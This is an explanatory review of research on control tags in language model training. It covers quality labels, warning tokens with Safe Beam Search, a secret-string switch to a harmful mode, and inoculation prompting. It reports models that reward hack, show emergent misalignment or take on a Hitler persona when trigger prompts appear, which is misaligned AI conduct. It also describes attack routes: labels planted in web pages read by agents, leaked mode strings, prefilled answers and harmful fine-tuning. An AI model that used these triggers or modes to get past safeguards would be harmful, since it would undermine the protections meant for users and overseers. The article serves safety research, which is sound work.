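Wang and colleagues then tested the undesirable label by replacing the GPT-4 template with the GPT-3.5 one, and performance fell substantially. This confirms that someone who controls the whole template can use the label to lower performance. A chat user, who controls less, could type the weaker label into a message, but the template would still put the GPT-4 label after it, directly before the answer.

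Wang and colleagues found that labels worked much better in training when they appeared at every turn than when they appeared only at the start of a conversation. They think models tend to forget an opening instruction as the conversation grows. If so, a single label from a user might have little effect against one that the template repeats at every turn, although they did not test the two in conflict.

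### Why a token filter cannot block ordinary words

A provider can configure its tokenizer so that typed text never becomes a reserved token. This does not work for a label made of common words, because ordinary requests contain the same tokens. For example, someone who asks about low blood pressure needs the word "low", and someone who wants help with a website needs to give its address.

A provider could instead search for the label's exact format, such as a grade in brackets at the start of a message. This would stop the simplest attempts with few false alarms, but it would miss paraphrases. The invented web addresses also show that a label can work without matching anything in the training data, and a critique has no standard wording to search for.

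The provider's own label is probably a better protection than a filter. If the application always puts a favourable grade in the system message, a user can add a second label but cannot delete the first. How the model responds to conflicting labels depends on their order, their distance from the answer and how strongly the model prioritises system messages over user messages. Cui, Gao, Fan, Wang and their colleagues all inserted the labels themselves, in the places where the model had learned to expect them, so their results don't show how much effect a label has in the middle of a user's message.

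### What would an attacker gain?

A user who makes a chatbot give worse answers mostly harms themselves. For example, switching OpenChat to its weaker mode would at best produce answers like those of GPT-3.5, which was already a public product. A low-quality mode is a security problem only if it hurts someone else or produces something that the default mode would withhold.

**More errors** can hurt someone else when an outsider plants the label. Suppose a company's assistant reads supplier web pages and calculates which offer is cheapest. A supplier could hide a low-quality label in its page, hoping the assistant will make mistakes in the comparison. The damage would be considerable if the label worked as it did in the mathematics run, where "low" scored about 20 points below "high" on word problems. But the supplier cannot choose whom the errors favour, so an outsider who can place text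 in the assistant's input would usually do better to write false prices or a direct instruction.

**Weaker refusals** would be more useful to an attacker, but quality labels may not produce them. The judge in Introspective Training does not score harm, so it might give a low grade to a short refusal, which contains few facts and teaches little, and a high grade to a clear, accurate guide to something dangerous. If so, the "low" label would make the model refuse more often, and "high" would be the risky label.

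The opposite could happen if safety training used only one label. If a developer put the "high" label on every conversation in which the assistant declines a harmful request, the model would practise refusing only under that label and might refuse less reliably under "low". A developer could guard against this by including refusals under every label. Cui and colleagues tested mathematics, programming, general knowledge and instruction following, but not refusals, so their results do not show which effect is larger.

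**Insecure code** could also harm people other than the user, because programs written with an assistant often go into products. An outsider might put an unfavourable label in a file that a coding assistant reads, so that it writes vulnerable code for the project's owner. The results for code give this idea little support. Scores were no worse under "low" than under "high" on either programming test, HumanEval or MBPP, and the most common failures apart from wrong answers were undefined names and missing libraries, which a programmer notices as soon as the program runs. But neither test checks for security flaws, which often go unnoticed because the program otherwise works, so good scores under "low" do not show that the code is safe.

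The answer might change if the judge measured security. A developer could tag code using a vulnerability scanner, much as Korbak and colleagues did using a style guide. The unfavourable label would then mark the code that an attacker wants. That label would function as a safety label even if the developer called it a quality grade.

**Offensive text** is the clearest case of this. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) put plain sentences before training passages, describing them as toxic or non-toxic. A commercial classifier scored passages of 2,000 tokens from 0 to 1. Those scoring at least 0.5 could be labelled toxic, those below 0.1 could be labelled non-toxic, and the rest stayed unlabelled. To help the model generalise, the researchers chose at random among alternative wordings and left 10% of the eligible passages unlabelled.

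Putting a non-toxic label before the prompt reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts by about 61%, averaged over models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Replacing the toxic passages with clean ones reduced that chance by only 17%. In a model with 8.3 billion parameters, the label reduced it by 69.5%. The labels did not harm performance on ordinary language tests.

Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that their labels could serve the opposite purpose, since the toxic label would make the model generate toxic text. They did not measure the size of this effect because they added only the non-toxic label in their tests. The effect may be strong, because only about 4% of passages reached the toxic threshold, so the passages labelled toxic were probably much more consistently toxic than those labelled "bad" in the toxicity experiment of Korbak and colleagues. Because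 the wording of the labels varied, the model may also have learned to respond to their meaning, in which case a paraphrase could work too.

A test of the toxic label would also need a similar model trained without the label, since a modern assistant might write offensive text on request anyway.

### Labels in models that people can use

OpenChat is a public model with an undesirable plain-text label. Wang and colleagues released its weights, data and code, and their paper prints both versions of the template, so anyone who runs the model can select the weaker source. Gao and colleagues released their models too. CTRL and PaLM 2, described earlier, also used control tags in pretraining.

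Introspective Training is more closely connected to current products, because NVIDIA develops and releases language models. In some runs, Cui and colleagues continued training a 12-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on NVIDIA's own pretraining data. They present these runs as experiments and don't name any released model that uses the grades. None of the papers discussed here identifies a current commercial assistant that uses quality or source labels, though a company could use them without announcing it.

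## What happens when unsafe content gets a token or mode of its own?

Quality and source labels mark harmful text only indirectly, but two other designs mark it explicitly. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues trained a model to predict a warning token in unsafe text, so that the operator could steer the model away from such text. In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to give unsafe answers when the operator puts a secret string in the system prompt.

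### A warning token inside unsafe text

Maini and colleagues built SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and used language models to rewrite much of the harmful text. Mildly harmful passages became explanations of the risks. The worst passages became conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and some of these became moral lessons.

They also trained on unsafe text with a warning token mixed into it. They inserted the token before each word after the first with a probability of 5%, so a passage of 400 words gets about 20 warnings. Safe text never contains the token. Rates of 3% and 10% gave less protection. They put a small share of tagged answers into the instruction-tuning conversations too, so that the finished assistant would still predict the token correctly.

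Because the placement is random, the token could come next at almost any point in an unsafe passage. If the model learned this pattern perfectly, it would give the token a probability of about

0.05 × p(the passage is unsafe | the text so far)

The probability the model assigns to the unsafe-content token is close to zero in a cake recipe and close to 5% in a threatening letter. The operator can read this probability from the model's ordinary predictions, without a separate classifier.

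### Safe Beam Search

Beam search is a way of generating text that keeps several drafts at once and extends them in parallel. Safe Beam Search adds a check for the warning token. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It lists the most probable next tokens for each draft.
2. It adds each of these tokens to its draft, which gives a larger set of candidates, and updates each candidate's overall probability.
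3. It runs the model on every candidate to find the probability that the warning token would come next.
4. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest warning probabilities.
5. It keeps the most probable of the remaining candidates as the new drafts.

Finally, it returns the most probable draft. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used 10 drafts and answers of 256 tokens.

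In one step with invented numbers, the program keeps two drafts, and the text so far is "My neighbour plays loud music at night, so I will".

| Next word | Probability | Probability of a warning after it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| threaten | 0.40 | 0.030 | Discarded |
| ask | 0.30 | 0.001 | Kept |
| hurt | 0.10 | 0.045 | Discarded |
| write | 0.08 | 0.001 | Kept |

Ordinary beam search would have kept "threaten" and "ask".

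The check takes extra computation, because the model has to process candidates that the program then throws away. It also only compares candidates with each other, so the program discards half of them even if all are harmless, and keeps the less suspicious half even if all are harmful. However, the model sometimes writes the warning token itself. Sam and colleagues end the answer when this happens and suggest that a service could then show a standard refusal.

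### How much does the tag contribute?

*Safety Pretraining* reports that the whole package reduced the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a model does what the attacker wanted, which here meant complying with harmful requests from standard test sets. Both figures come from models that had been through a further round of harmless fine-tuning, on the GSM8K mathematics problems. The paper's main chart, which puts the final figure at 8.3%, also covers the earlier stages:

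| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining, ordinary generation | Safety pretraining with Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After harmless fine-tuning | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

After instruction tuning, all three versions look safe. A little training on harmless mathematics data then undoes most of the protection in the standard model.

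Maini and colleagues also added the changes to the training data one at a time and measured each model after the mathematics training. Keeping only the safest text raised the rate from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding the rewritten passages then lowered it to 33.6%, adding the refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding the moral lessons lowered it to 23.0%. None of these steps used the warning token, so the token and the search together seem to account for the last 14.7 points of the 30.5-point fall. The experiment doesn't separate their effects, but the token probably does little by itself, since *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the tagging as substantially less effective without the search.

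In another comparison, Maini and colleagues introduced the token only during instruction tuning, after standard pretraining. After the mathematics training, that model's attack success rate was about 30%, compared with about 8% for the model tagged during pretraining. They conclude that the tags have to be introduced early. However, the 8% model's training also included the rewritten text and refusals, which may explain part of the gap.

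Sam and colleagues tested timing more directly by starting all the interventions at the beginning of pretraining, or after 20% or 60% of it. With Safe Beam Search, the earliest start gave the safest models in most tests. The exception was an attack that optimises a string of characters to add to a request, which models with a later start resisted better. A simple classifier using the models' internal activations also separated safe from harmful text most cleanly when the tags had been there from the start. This separation helps Safe Beam Search, but it might also make the unsafe mode easier to select.

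On harmless instructions, an early start combined with the search led to slightly more refusals, although more of the remaining answers were helpful.

### Running SafeLM without the search

The search is part of the software that serves the model, so an operator can leave it out. The project page for *Safety Pretraining* describes the code, data and weights as open source, so anyone who downloads them can leave it out too. Without the search, the rate after harmless fine-tuning is 23.0%, nearly three times the rate with it but well below the 38.8% for standard pretraining.

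Li and colleagues tested SafeLM with stronger attacks. It refused almost all plain harmful requests, but often complied when they added an optimised string to the request or wrote the first words of a compliant answer for it. After they fine-tuned it on harmful questions with harmful answers, the attack success rate rose above 75%, and was still above 60% with Safe Beam Search. One likely reason is that the harmful answers contained no warning tokens, so the model learned to write such text without predicting a warning. That would have left the search with few predicted warnings to use.

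### What if a user typed the warning token?

None of these three groups reports putting the warning token into a user's prompt, so its effect there is unknown. The training gives some reason for concern, because Maini and colleagues intended the token to signal that the surrounding content needs cautious interpretation, but pretraining teaches the model to continue the unsafe passage after the token, as with the "bad" token of Korbak and colleagues.

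The random placement might also make this token more effective inside a user's message. In training, SafeLM's token appeared throughout unsafe passages, while Lee and colleagues' token appeared only directly before the answer, so a user's message is a less unusual place for SafeLM's token. However, instruction tuning trained SafeLM to refuse harmful requests, and it may do so just as reliably with the token present.

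A typed warning could also weaken the search. If the token made every candidate look like part of an unsafe passage, all the warning probabilities would move towards 5%. The search relies on differences between these probabilities, so it would get worse at telling candidates apart. Whether a chat user can enter the token depends on the provider's tokenizer.

### A verdict after the text

Li and colleagues propose a different use of predicted tags. They split the training text into segments of up to about 100 words and put a "safe" or "unsafe" verdict after each one. An end-of-text token follows every "unsafe" verdict, so the model learns to end its answer there and needs no special search.

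With this design, an attacker would gain little by supplying the "unsafe" tag and would instead want to forge a "safe" verdict. Li and colleagues came close to testing this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects, where a model should explain what a drug does but refuse to name one that causes a given harm. They started the model's answer with either a "safe" verdict or an ordinary word and counted whichever worked better. The attack succeeded 7.6% of the time against the model trained with verdicts, compared with 30.6% against a model trained on the same facts without them.

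This is encouraging, but the model had only 135 million parameters. Without separate results for the two openings, we also can't tell whether the forged verdict helped the attacker. The attack requires control over the start of the answer, which chat users normally don't have.

How well the verdicts work also depends on the operator. In a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning was 7% when the provider mixed a few safety examples into the fine-tuning data and started each answer with the marker that introduces a verdict. Without these two measures, the rate was 79.5%, and nobody can enforce them on a downloaded model.

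### One model with three modes

Si and colleagues, at Qiyuan Tech in Beijing, wanted a single model that could serve the public and also produce harmful text for internal red-teaming, in which a company attacks its own systems to find their faults. They started with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, and had it write three answers to each of 10,977 English and 16,521 Chinese prompts. The positive answer is helpful and lawful, the rejective answer is a refusal, and the negative answer ignores safety rules.

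They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own answers, mixed with ordinary conversations, using the standard next-token loss. The system prompt for each answer included a string that stood for the answer's mode. They call these strings "magic tokens", but the strings are random sequences of letters and digits, not reserved tokens, so anyone who knows one can type it.

Every prompt appears with three different answers, and only the string indicates which one comes next. The model therefore can't predict the answers well unless it uses the string, which makes this an especially direct way to train a switch. The results over five English test sets confirm that it works:

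| Mode selected | Safe and helpful | Refusal | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 95.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Rejective | 11.4% | 88.6% | 0.0% |
| Negative | 31.8% | 0.4% | 67.8% |

Changing the string from positive to negative makes harmful answers more than a hundred times as common. The negative mode's average includes harmless questions, which have no obvious harmful answer. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, 87% of the negative mode's answers were harmful.

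Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B already wrote the negative answers when Si and colleagues prompted it to. Fine-tuning made the same behaviour available through a short string. Si and colleagues don't report whether their original prompts would still work on the fine-tuned model in its positive mode.

### Did the model need an unfiltered mode?

Si and colleagues also calculated a safety score, the total points as a percentage of the maximum. A harmful answer gets 0 points, a refusal 1 and a safe, helpful answer 2. Their own classifier assigned the points, and it agreed with human reviewers on 97.5% of a sample of 2,540 answers.

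| Model | English score | Chinese score |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 78.29 | 73.66 |
| Fine-tuned on positive answers only | 93.03 | 89.13 |
| The same, followed by preference training | 97.58 | 92.80 |
| Three modes, positive string | 97.55 | 95.03 |

The preference training used the same three kinds of answer as the three-mode model. But it taught the model to favour positive answers over refusals and refusals over harmful answers, so the harmful answers served only as examples of what to avoid. The resulting model matched the three-mode model's English score and had no string to select a harmful mode, although the three-mode model did better in Chinese and needed only one stage of training. A developer who wants safe answers therefore gains little from the unfiltered mode. A company could use a separate model for red-teaming, though it would then have to maintain two models.

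### How far apart are the modes?

To measure the separation between modes, Si and colleagues looked at the logits, or raw scores, for the first token of each answer. They grouped the answers by whether they turned out to be safe, refusing or harmful, and calculated for each answer

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from answers of the same kind and b is its average distance from the nearest other kind. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and values near zero mean that the groups overlap.

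The average was 0.131 for the three-mode model and 0.033 for the original. Si and colleagues describe 0.131 as more than ten times higher than the values for most of the comparison models, but it is about four times the original's value and still indicates considerable overlap. The comparison also favours their model, because they pooled its answers under all three strings but did not give the other models a similar range of instructions.

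They treat the separation as evidence of robustness. It suggests that the string affects the answer from its first token. But it doesn't measure how hard the harmful mode is to reach by other means, and a well-separated harmful mode could be more useful to an attacker who manages to reach it.

### A warning compared with a command

In SafeLM, the model predicts the token as a warning, and the operator's software has to avoid it. The other design relies on the operator to supply the negative string, which the model follows as a command.

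SafeLM's protection depends on the operator running the search for every answer. Without the search, the model still produces the warning probabilities, but nothing uses them. The protection doesn't rely on keeping the token secret, since its spelling is public.

The three-mode model needs no special software while it generates text, and it is fairly safe even without a string. In Si and colleagues' tests, a version trained on both English and Chinese data scored 97.45 in English with the positive string and 93.97 with no system prompt. The danger is that an application developer who knew the negative string could put it in the system prompt, where the model learned to respond to it, and expect results like those in the table of modes. A chat user could put it only in a message, and Si and colleagues report no test of the negative string there.

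### Is secrecy enough?

Si and colleagues argue that users can't trigger the negative mode because the server adds the string where they can't see it. This is a good defence against guessing. Eight random lowercase letters and digits have about 2.8 trillion combinations, so an attacker making a thousand guesses a second would need about 45 years on average.

Si and colleagues also tested random strings, which lowered the English score to 90.83, about three points below the score with no string. They concluded in their August 2025 preprint that this protects against prompt injection. In the conference version, they more cautiously state that invalid strings lead to safe behaviour and that operators should protect the real ones as they would a system prompt.

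A refusal loses a point, as a harmful answer does, so the score can't show whether random strings made the model more harmful or just made it refuse more. On the English jailbreak prompts, the model scored 83.35 with a random string, so at most 16.65% of its answers were harmful. This is far below the 70% the English-only model reached on the same prompts with the negative string. Random strings therefore don't seem to switch on the negative mode, but the test doesn't measure what an attacker could do with the real string.

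Such a string could leak through source code, logs or a former employee. Extracting the public service's system prompt would be less useful to an attacker, because it should contain only the positive string. The paper prints a string for each mode, including the negative one, which would have been a serious leak if the model had been public.

A leak would also be harder to repair than a stolen password. A company can change a password in minutes, but replacing this string means retraining the model, because the model has learned its response to it. In the meantime, the provider could block the exact string in users' messages, but a slightly different string might still work because a model doesn't require an exact match. Si and colleagues did not test strings that differ from the real one by only a character or two.

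Attackers may not need the string. On the jailbreak prompts, 3% of the answers were harmful even in the positive mode. That rate is low, but the prompts come from a fixed public set, and an attacker who adapted to this model might do better. Keeping the string secret is therefore a reasonable barrier against ordinary users of a hosted service, but it does not remove the harmful mode or prevent attackers from reaching it in other ways.

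### What the developers released

Si and colleagues withheld the full model, citing "the potential risks associated with the negative mode" in their code repository. This is consistent with their argument about secrecy, which covers only a hosted service. Someone with the weights could make unlimited attempts to find the string, or fine-tune the model to behave badly without it. Si and colleagues leave preventing misuse of the negative mode to future work.

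A related model, TinyR1-Safety-8B, uses plain English phrases in the system prompt in place of secret strings. It offers a positive mode, a rejective mode and a general mode for requests unrelated to safety. The model card for the larger MergeR1-32B also describes putting control signals into the training data so that the model can switch modes.

The repository describes TinyR1-Safety-8B as a model in which "only safe behaviors are exposed". This could mean that Si and colleagues left the negative answers out of its training, or only that they did not publish a phrase for selecting them. If the negative answers were in the training data, the published weights would contain a harmful mode, possibly one that users could switch on with a phrase much easier to guess than a random string.

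## Do system prompts added during fine-tuning leave a usable trigger?

Si and colleagues put an instruction in the system prompt so that an operator could later use it to select an unsafe mode. Inoculation prompting adds a similar instruction requesting an unwanted trait, but the developer hopes the trait will disappear when they delete the request. The request is a control tag written as an ordinary sentence. In small fine-tuning experiments, restoring it often brings the trait back, and some harmless sentences do too.

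Two groups published the method in October 2025 under the same title, *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) mostly studied side effects of fine-tuning, and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied how to learn a skill from flawed examples.

### The procedure

Suppose a developer has thousands of programming problems with solutions that cheat by returning the answer the test expects. The developer wants a model to learn Python from them without learning to cheat.

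1. The developer writes an instruction that asks for code that passes only the given test.
2. They add it to every training prompt and leave the solutions unchanged.
3. They fine-tune the model with the usual next-token loss.
4. They remove the instruction before anyone uses the model.

Each training pair of a prompt and an answer, (x, y), becomes (x′, y), where x′ is the prompt with the instruction added. Training raises p(y | x′), but the deployed model samples its answers from p(y | x). The method works if the useful skill carries over from x′ to x and the cheating doesn't.

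Korbak and colleagues had to score every sentence, whereas here one description of the bad behaviour can cover the whole dataset. But the developer has to know what the bad behaviour is before training begins.

Tan and colleagues put the instruction in the system prompt. Wichers and colleagues put it in the user's message because this did less harm to the model's abilities in early tests. Their choice affects security because chat users can write in the same place where the instruction appeared during training.

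### What the first experiments found

In their simplest test, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. But when every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered new questions in English, though still often in capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect.

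Tan and colleagues then studied emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, may also praise dictators or give dangerous medical advice. Their three datasets covered insecure code, cheating on evaluation criteria, and odd but harmless tastes in art and music. Adding a single instruction during fine-tuning that described the assistant as malicious greatly reduced emergent misalignment from all three. The models still showed the narrow habit without the instruction, so a model inoculated this way would still write insecure code by default.

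Wichers and colleagues tested four kinds of flawed data:

- programming solutions that cheat on the visible test
- restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance predicts a high rating
- mathematics conversations in which the user is always right
- Reddit replies that are both persuasive and abusive

With a suitable instruction, the models picked up less of the bad behaviour and kept most of the useful skill. In the programming experiment, the training data contained only cheating solutions, yet with two of the four instructions the model solved more problems correctly after fine-tuning than before.

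The mathematics result may be weaker than it looked. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false answer on a rebuilt version of that test.

### Why the instruction should already work before training

Training changes a model most where its predictions are wrong. Suppose a model would cheat on 1% of problems by default and on 60% when told to. If we treat the decision to cheat as a single prediction, the loss on a cheating example is −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 without the instruction and −ln 0.60 ≈ 0.5 with it. With the instruction, the model has little left to learn about cheating, so most of the loss comes from other things, such as Python syntax.

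Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by teaching a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these invented facts worked as inoculation only after the model had been taught them.

Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each candidate instruction brought out the bad behaviour before fine-tuning, and compared this with how well it worked as inoculation. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for the Reddit replies, and 0.57 for both the mathematics conversations and one of the programming models. They recommend choosing an instruction by this measure, but the method isn't fully reliable. In the mathematics experiment, changing one verb in the instruction made it much less effective. Another programming model, Qwen 2, did not follow any of their instructions before fine-tuning, yet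 inoculation still worked on it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) similarly found that inoculation prompts often fail to bring out the trait before fine-tuning, possibly because the models refuse.

Someone who had worked on *Inoculation prompting* suggested a second explanation in the online discussion of the paper. The instruction may make the model behave worse than the training data, so fitting the data would not require strengthening the model's tendency to cheat. This explanation also requires the model to obey the instruction before training.

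Both explanations imply that a good inoculation prompt is likely to be a good trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Joseph Bejjani fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice. How well a prompt prevented emergent misalignment correlated almost perfectly with how strongly it brought the misalignment back.

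### Use in training Claude

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting on its commercial models. Dubiński and colleagues describe a November 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without properly doing the task. Models that learned to reward hack in the company's production reinforcement learning environments also became misaligned in other ways. Inoculation prompting reduced that wider misalignment by 75 to 90%, and the paper says Anthropic had begun using it to train Claude. According to Africa and Holmes, the company's 2026 risk reports describe it as part of high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

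### Insecure code with a "malicious" system prompt

Tan and colleagues acknowledged that some system prompts still brought out misalignment in their inoculated models. Dubiński and colleagues examined this more closely and call it conditional misalignment, meaning misaligned behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains cues resembling the training context.

The researchers fine-tuned eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code, using Tan and colleagues' "malicious assistant" system prompt. They asked eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and sampled 100 answers to each. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how well they fit human values. Answers below 30 counted as misaligned, and the researchers left out answers that were incoherent or were code.

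Restoring the original prompt produced misaligned answers, which is unsurprising because that prompt calls for malice. But prompts that only told the model to be truthful or direct, or that said the conversation had no restrictions, also produced them. A prompt that encouraged political incorrectness had an especially strong effect. Across the prompts, the rate of misaligned answers reached 31%.

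Dubiński and colleagues also gave these prompts to the original GPT-4.1 and to copies trained on secure code. Only the malicious prompt made either model misaligned, so the fine-tuning must have created the effect of the others. An application developer who wanted a chatbot to sound frank might well write one of those other prompts.

### The Hitler persona

The second dataset mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each of the 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. A model trained on this data behaves normally until a prompt asks for that format, and may then adopt Hitler's identity. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 with a system prompt about playing unexpected characters and asked each one for its name in the unusual format.

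| System prompt during the test | Inoculated models that answer "Hitler" | Uninoculated models |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most 1% of answers in seven of the ten models | 31% |
| The inoculation prompt | Nearly 100% | 0% |
| A similar prompt that asks for humour in roleplay | From 0% to 90%, depending on the training run | 69% |

One of the ten runs failed to suppress the persona, and the researchers left it out of the tests with other prompts.

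The second row is the paper's clearest evidence that inoculation can create a trigger. The prompt in that row almost always produced the persona in models trained with that prompt, but completely suppressed the persona in models trained without it. The third row is weaker evidence, because the humorous prompt also raised the rate in the uninoculated models.

A prompt that told the model never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at a substantial rate, as did seemingly unrelated prompts that shared a few words with the original. The effect on general misalignment was much smaller. Inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time with no system prompt and 13% with the inoculation prompt, compared with 11% for uninoculated models with no prompt.

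The trigger was much narrower with a different inoculation prompt, which was about answering as a famous person of the last century might. None of the models identified as Hitler without a system prompt. With that prompt they did so 90% of the time, and some paraphrases also worked, but deleting one descriptive phrase reduced the rate to zero. Dubiński and colleagues therefore treat the two prompts as examples and do not claim a general pattern. A developer who has tested only a few variations can't tell which kind of trigger the model has learned.

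### Why would a prompt with the opposite meaning work?

The model may have learned to react to a sentence's form or topic, which a negated version shares with the original. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues looked for signs of this in the model's hidden states in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026). They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 on five kinds of bad advice, again with the "malicious assistant" prompt. The smaller models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the original prompt.

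They then measured how similar many other system prompts were to the training prompt, using two methods. One used a separate program to compare the wording and meaning of the sentences, and the other compared the model's internal activations just before it began to answer. In the smaller model, similarity in activations had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how often each prompt caused misalignment, compared with 0.67 for similarity in text. In the larger model, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.51.

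The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the reported correlation comes from the internal layer where it was highest. Still, the result suggests that two sentences that look very different to a person can put the model in nearly the same state.

### Insecure code for a good reason

Inoculation can use varied instructions, and they don't have to describe the model as bad. In the original work on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code that users requested, in varied wording, for an acceptable purpose such as a class on computer security. These models seemed well behaved, and the researchers concluded that the stated purpose had kept them from learning malice.

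Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training and put classroom wording around the eight open questions. Almost none of GPT-4.1's answers to the plain questions were misaligned, but 7.1% were with the classroom wording. The rate was much higher for some questions, especially one about gender roles. For copies trained on secure code, the rate stayed near zero with or without the wording. The wording contained no harmful request and even included a statement that the answer would contain no intentional errors.

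GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with rates of 0.3% for the classroom wording and 0.4% when the question appeared inside a code template. The same data can therefore leave a trigger in one model and almost none in another from the same company.

This experiment is more relevant to chat users than the previous ones because the classroom wording was in the user's message. In the other tests, the trigger was a system prompt, and the researchers did not measure how well it would work in a user's message.

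### Does it help to train on the model's own answers?

In most of these experiments, the model learned from text written by another model or a person. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, which researchers call on-policy training. If a model already writes an answer when it sees the inoculation prompt, training on that answer should change the model less.

To test this, Dubiński and colleagues made Obvious Lies, a dataset of 6,000 trivia questions with confident wrong answers. The system prompt told the model to answer trivia incorrectly and everything else truthfully. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B each wrote a set of answers, and the researchers trained each model on both sets. They discarded answers containing a word that began with "a", so that even a model trained on its own answers would have something to learn.

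With the original prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the open questions 21.6% of the time after training on Qwen's answers and 11.6% after training on its own. The version trained on its own answers gave none under a harmless prompt of similar form or under one that asked for correct answers to trivia. So on-policy training removed the accidental triggers that the researchers tried, but only about halved the effect of the original prompt, which was the deliberate trigger.

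Results for other models were mixed:

| Model and experiment | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, first version | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, first version | 12.1% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, stricter filter on the answers | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, longer inoculation prompt | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, longer inoculation prompt | 16.1% | 15.1% |

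*Misaligned answers with the original inoculation prompt restored, from Dubiński and colleagues.*

A further experiment helps to explain the differences. Five models answered about 5,000 questions, and the researchers ranked the answers to each question by the probability DeepSeek-V3.1 assigned them before fine-tuning. After training on the most probable answers, DeepSeek was misaligned 0.2% of the time with the inoculation prompt. The rate rose to 8.7% for the fourth-ranked answers and fell slightly to 7.4% for the fifth. Qwen3-32B showed a similar rise, from 2.7% to 15.8%. The rate seems to depend on how improbable the training answers are for the model, and another model's answers are usually less probable than its own.

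On-policy training, in which a model trains on its own outputs, worked best with the educational data. Under the classroom wording, 8.0% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned after it was trained on insecure code written by Claude, and none were after it was trained on insecure code it had written itself. When the code was generated slightly differently, the figures were 7.3% and 0.05%.

### Does it help to include the reasoning?

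Models trained by reinforcement learning often write out their reasoning before they answer. Dubiński and colleagues suspected that this reasoning would act as extra inoculation, because it gives a harmless explanation for the bad answer, for example that the user wants a wrong answer.

The researchers had Qwen3-32B answer the trivia questions with its reasoning written out, and trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on those answers. With the inoculation prompt restored, DeepSeek's misalignment rate was 3.1% if the training data included the reasoning and 6.3% if the reasoning had been removed. Both rates are far below the 18.4% from the earlier DeepSeek run, but that run used a separate set of answers with a different length limit, so the fall from 6.3% to 3.1% is a better measure of the reasoning's effect.

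Training on DeepSeek's reasoning did not help Qwen3-32B, whose rate was 17.0%, compared with 15 to 16% in the earlier runs without reasoning. Neither on-policy training nor reasoning is therefore a dependable fix, although each helped at least one model a great deal.

### When a trait becomes tied to any fixed prompt

The standard explanation is that an inoculation prompt works because it describes the trait. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that part of the benefit comes from what they call conditionalization. If every training example begins with the same sentence, the model can learn to show its new habits only after that sentence, whatever its content. The habits then seem to disappear when the sentence is removed, and these can include useful ones.

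They tested the idea in seven setups, most based on experiments by Tan, Wichers and their colleagues. In some runs they replaced the inoculation prompt with an irrelevant one, such as a fact about Venus. In others they used thousands of rephrasings of the inoculation prompt, so the model could not rely on one exact sentence.

Irrelevant prompts suppressed some traits in five of the seven setups. In the test with Spanish and capitals, they made the traits generalise better, and the programming test was inconclusive. Fixed inoculation prompts usually weakened the good trait along with the bad one.

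Rephrasing the prompt often restored the good trait. One model learning to write in French without using capitals recovered its French and still avoided capitals. Usually, though, the bad trait came back too. With insecure code, rephrasing undid all of the reduction in emergent misalignment, and with reward hacking it undid most of it. The developer therefore has to choose between a fixed prompt, which suppresses the good trait along with the bad one, and a varied prompt, which usually lets the bad trait return.

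Riché and Warncke think conditionalization explains only part of the effect. They say that when inoculation works well, it mainly affects the trait the prompt names. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that an irrelevant prompt did not prevent emergent misalignment from insecure code. Riché and Warncke did find one irrelevant prompt that significantly reduced emergent misalignment, but they used weaker models and only one training run per condition, so this one conflicting result is weak evidence.

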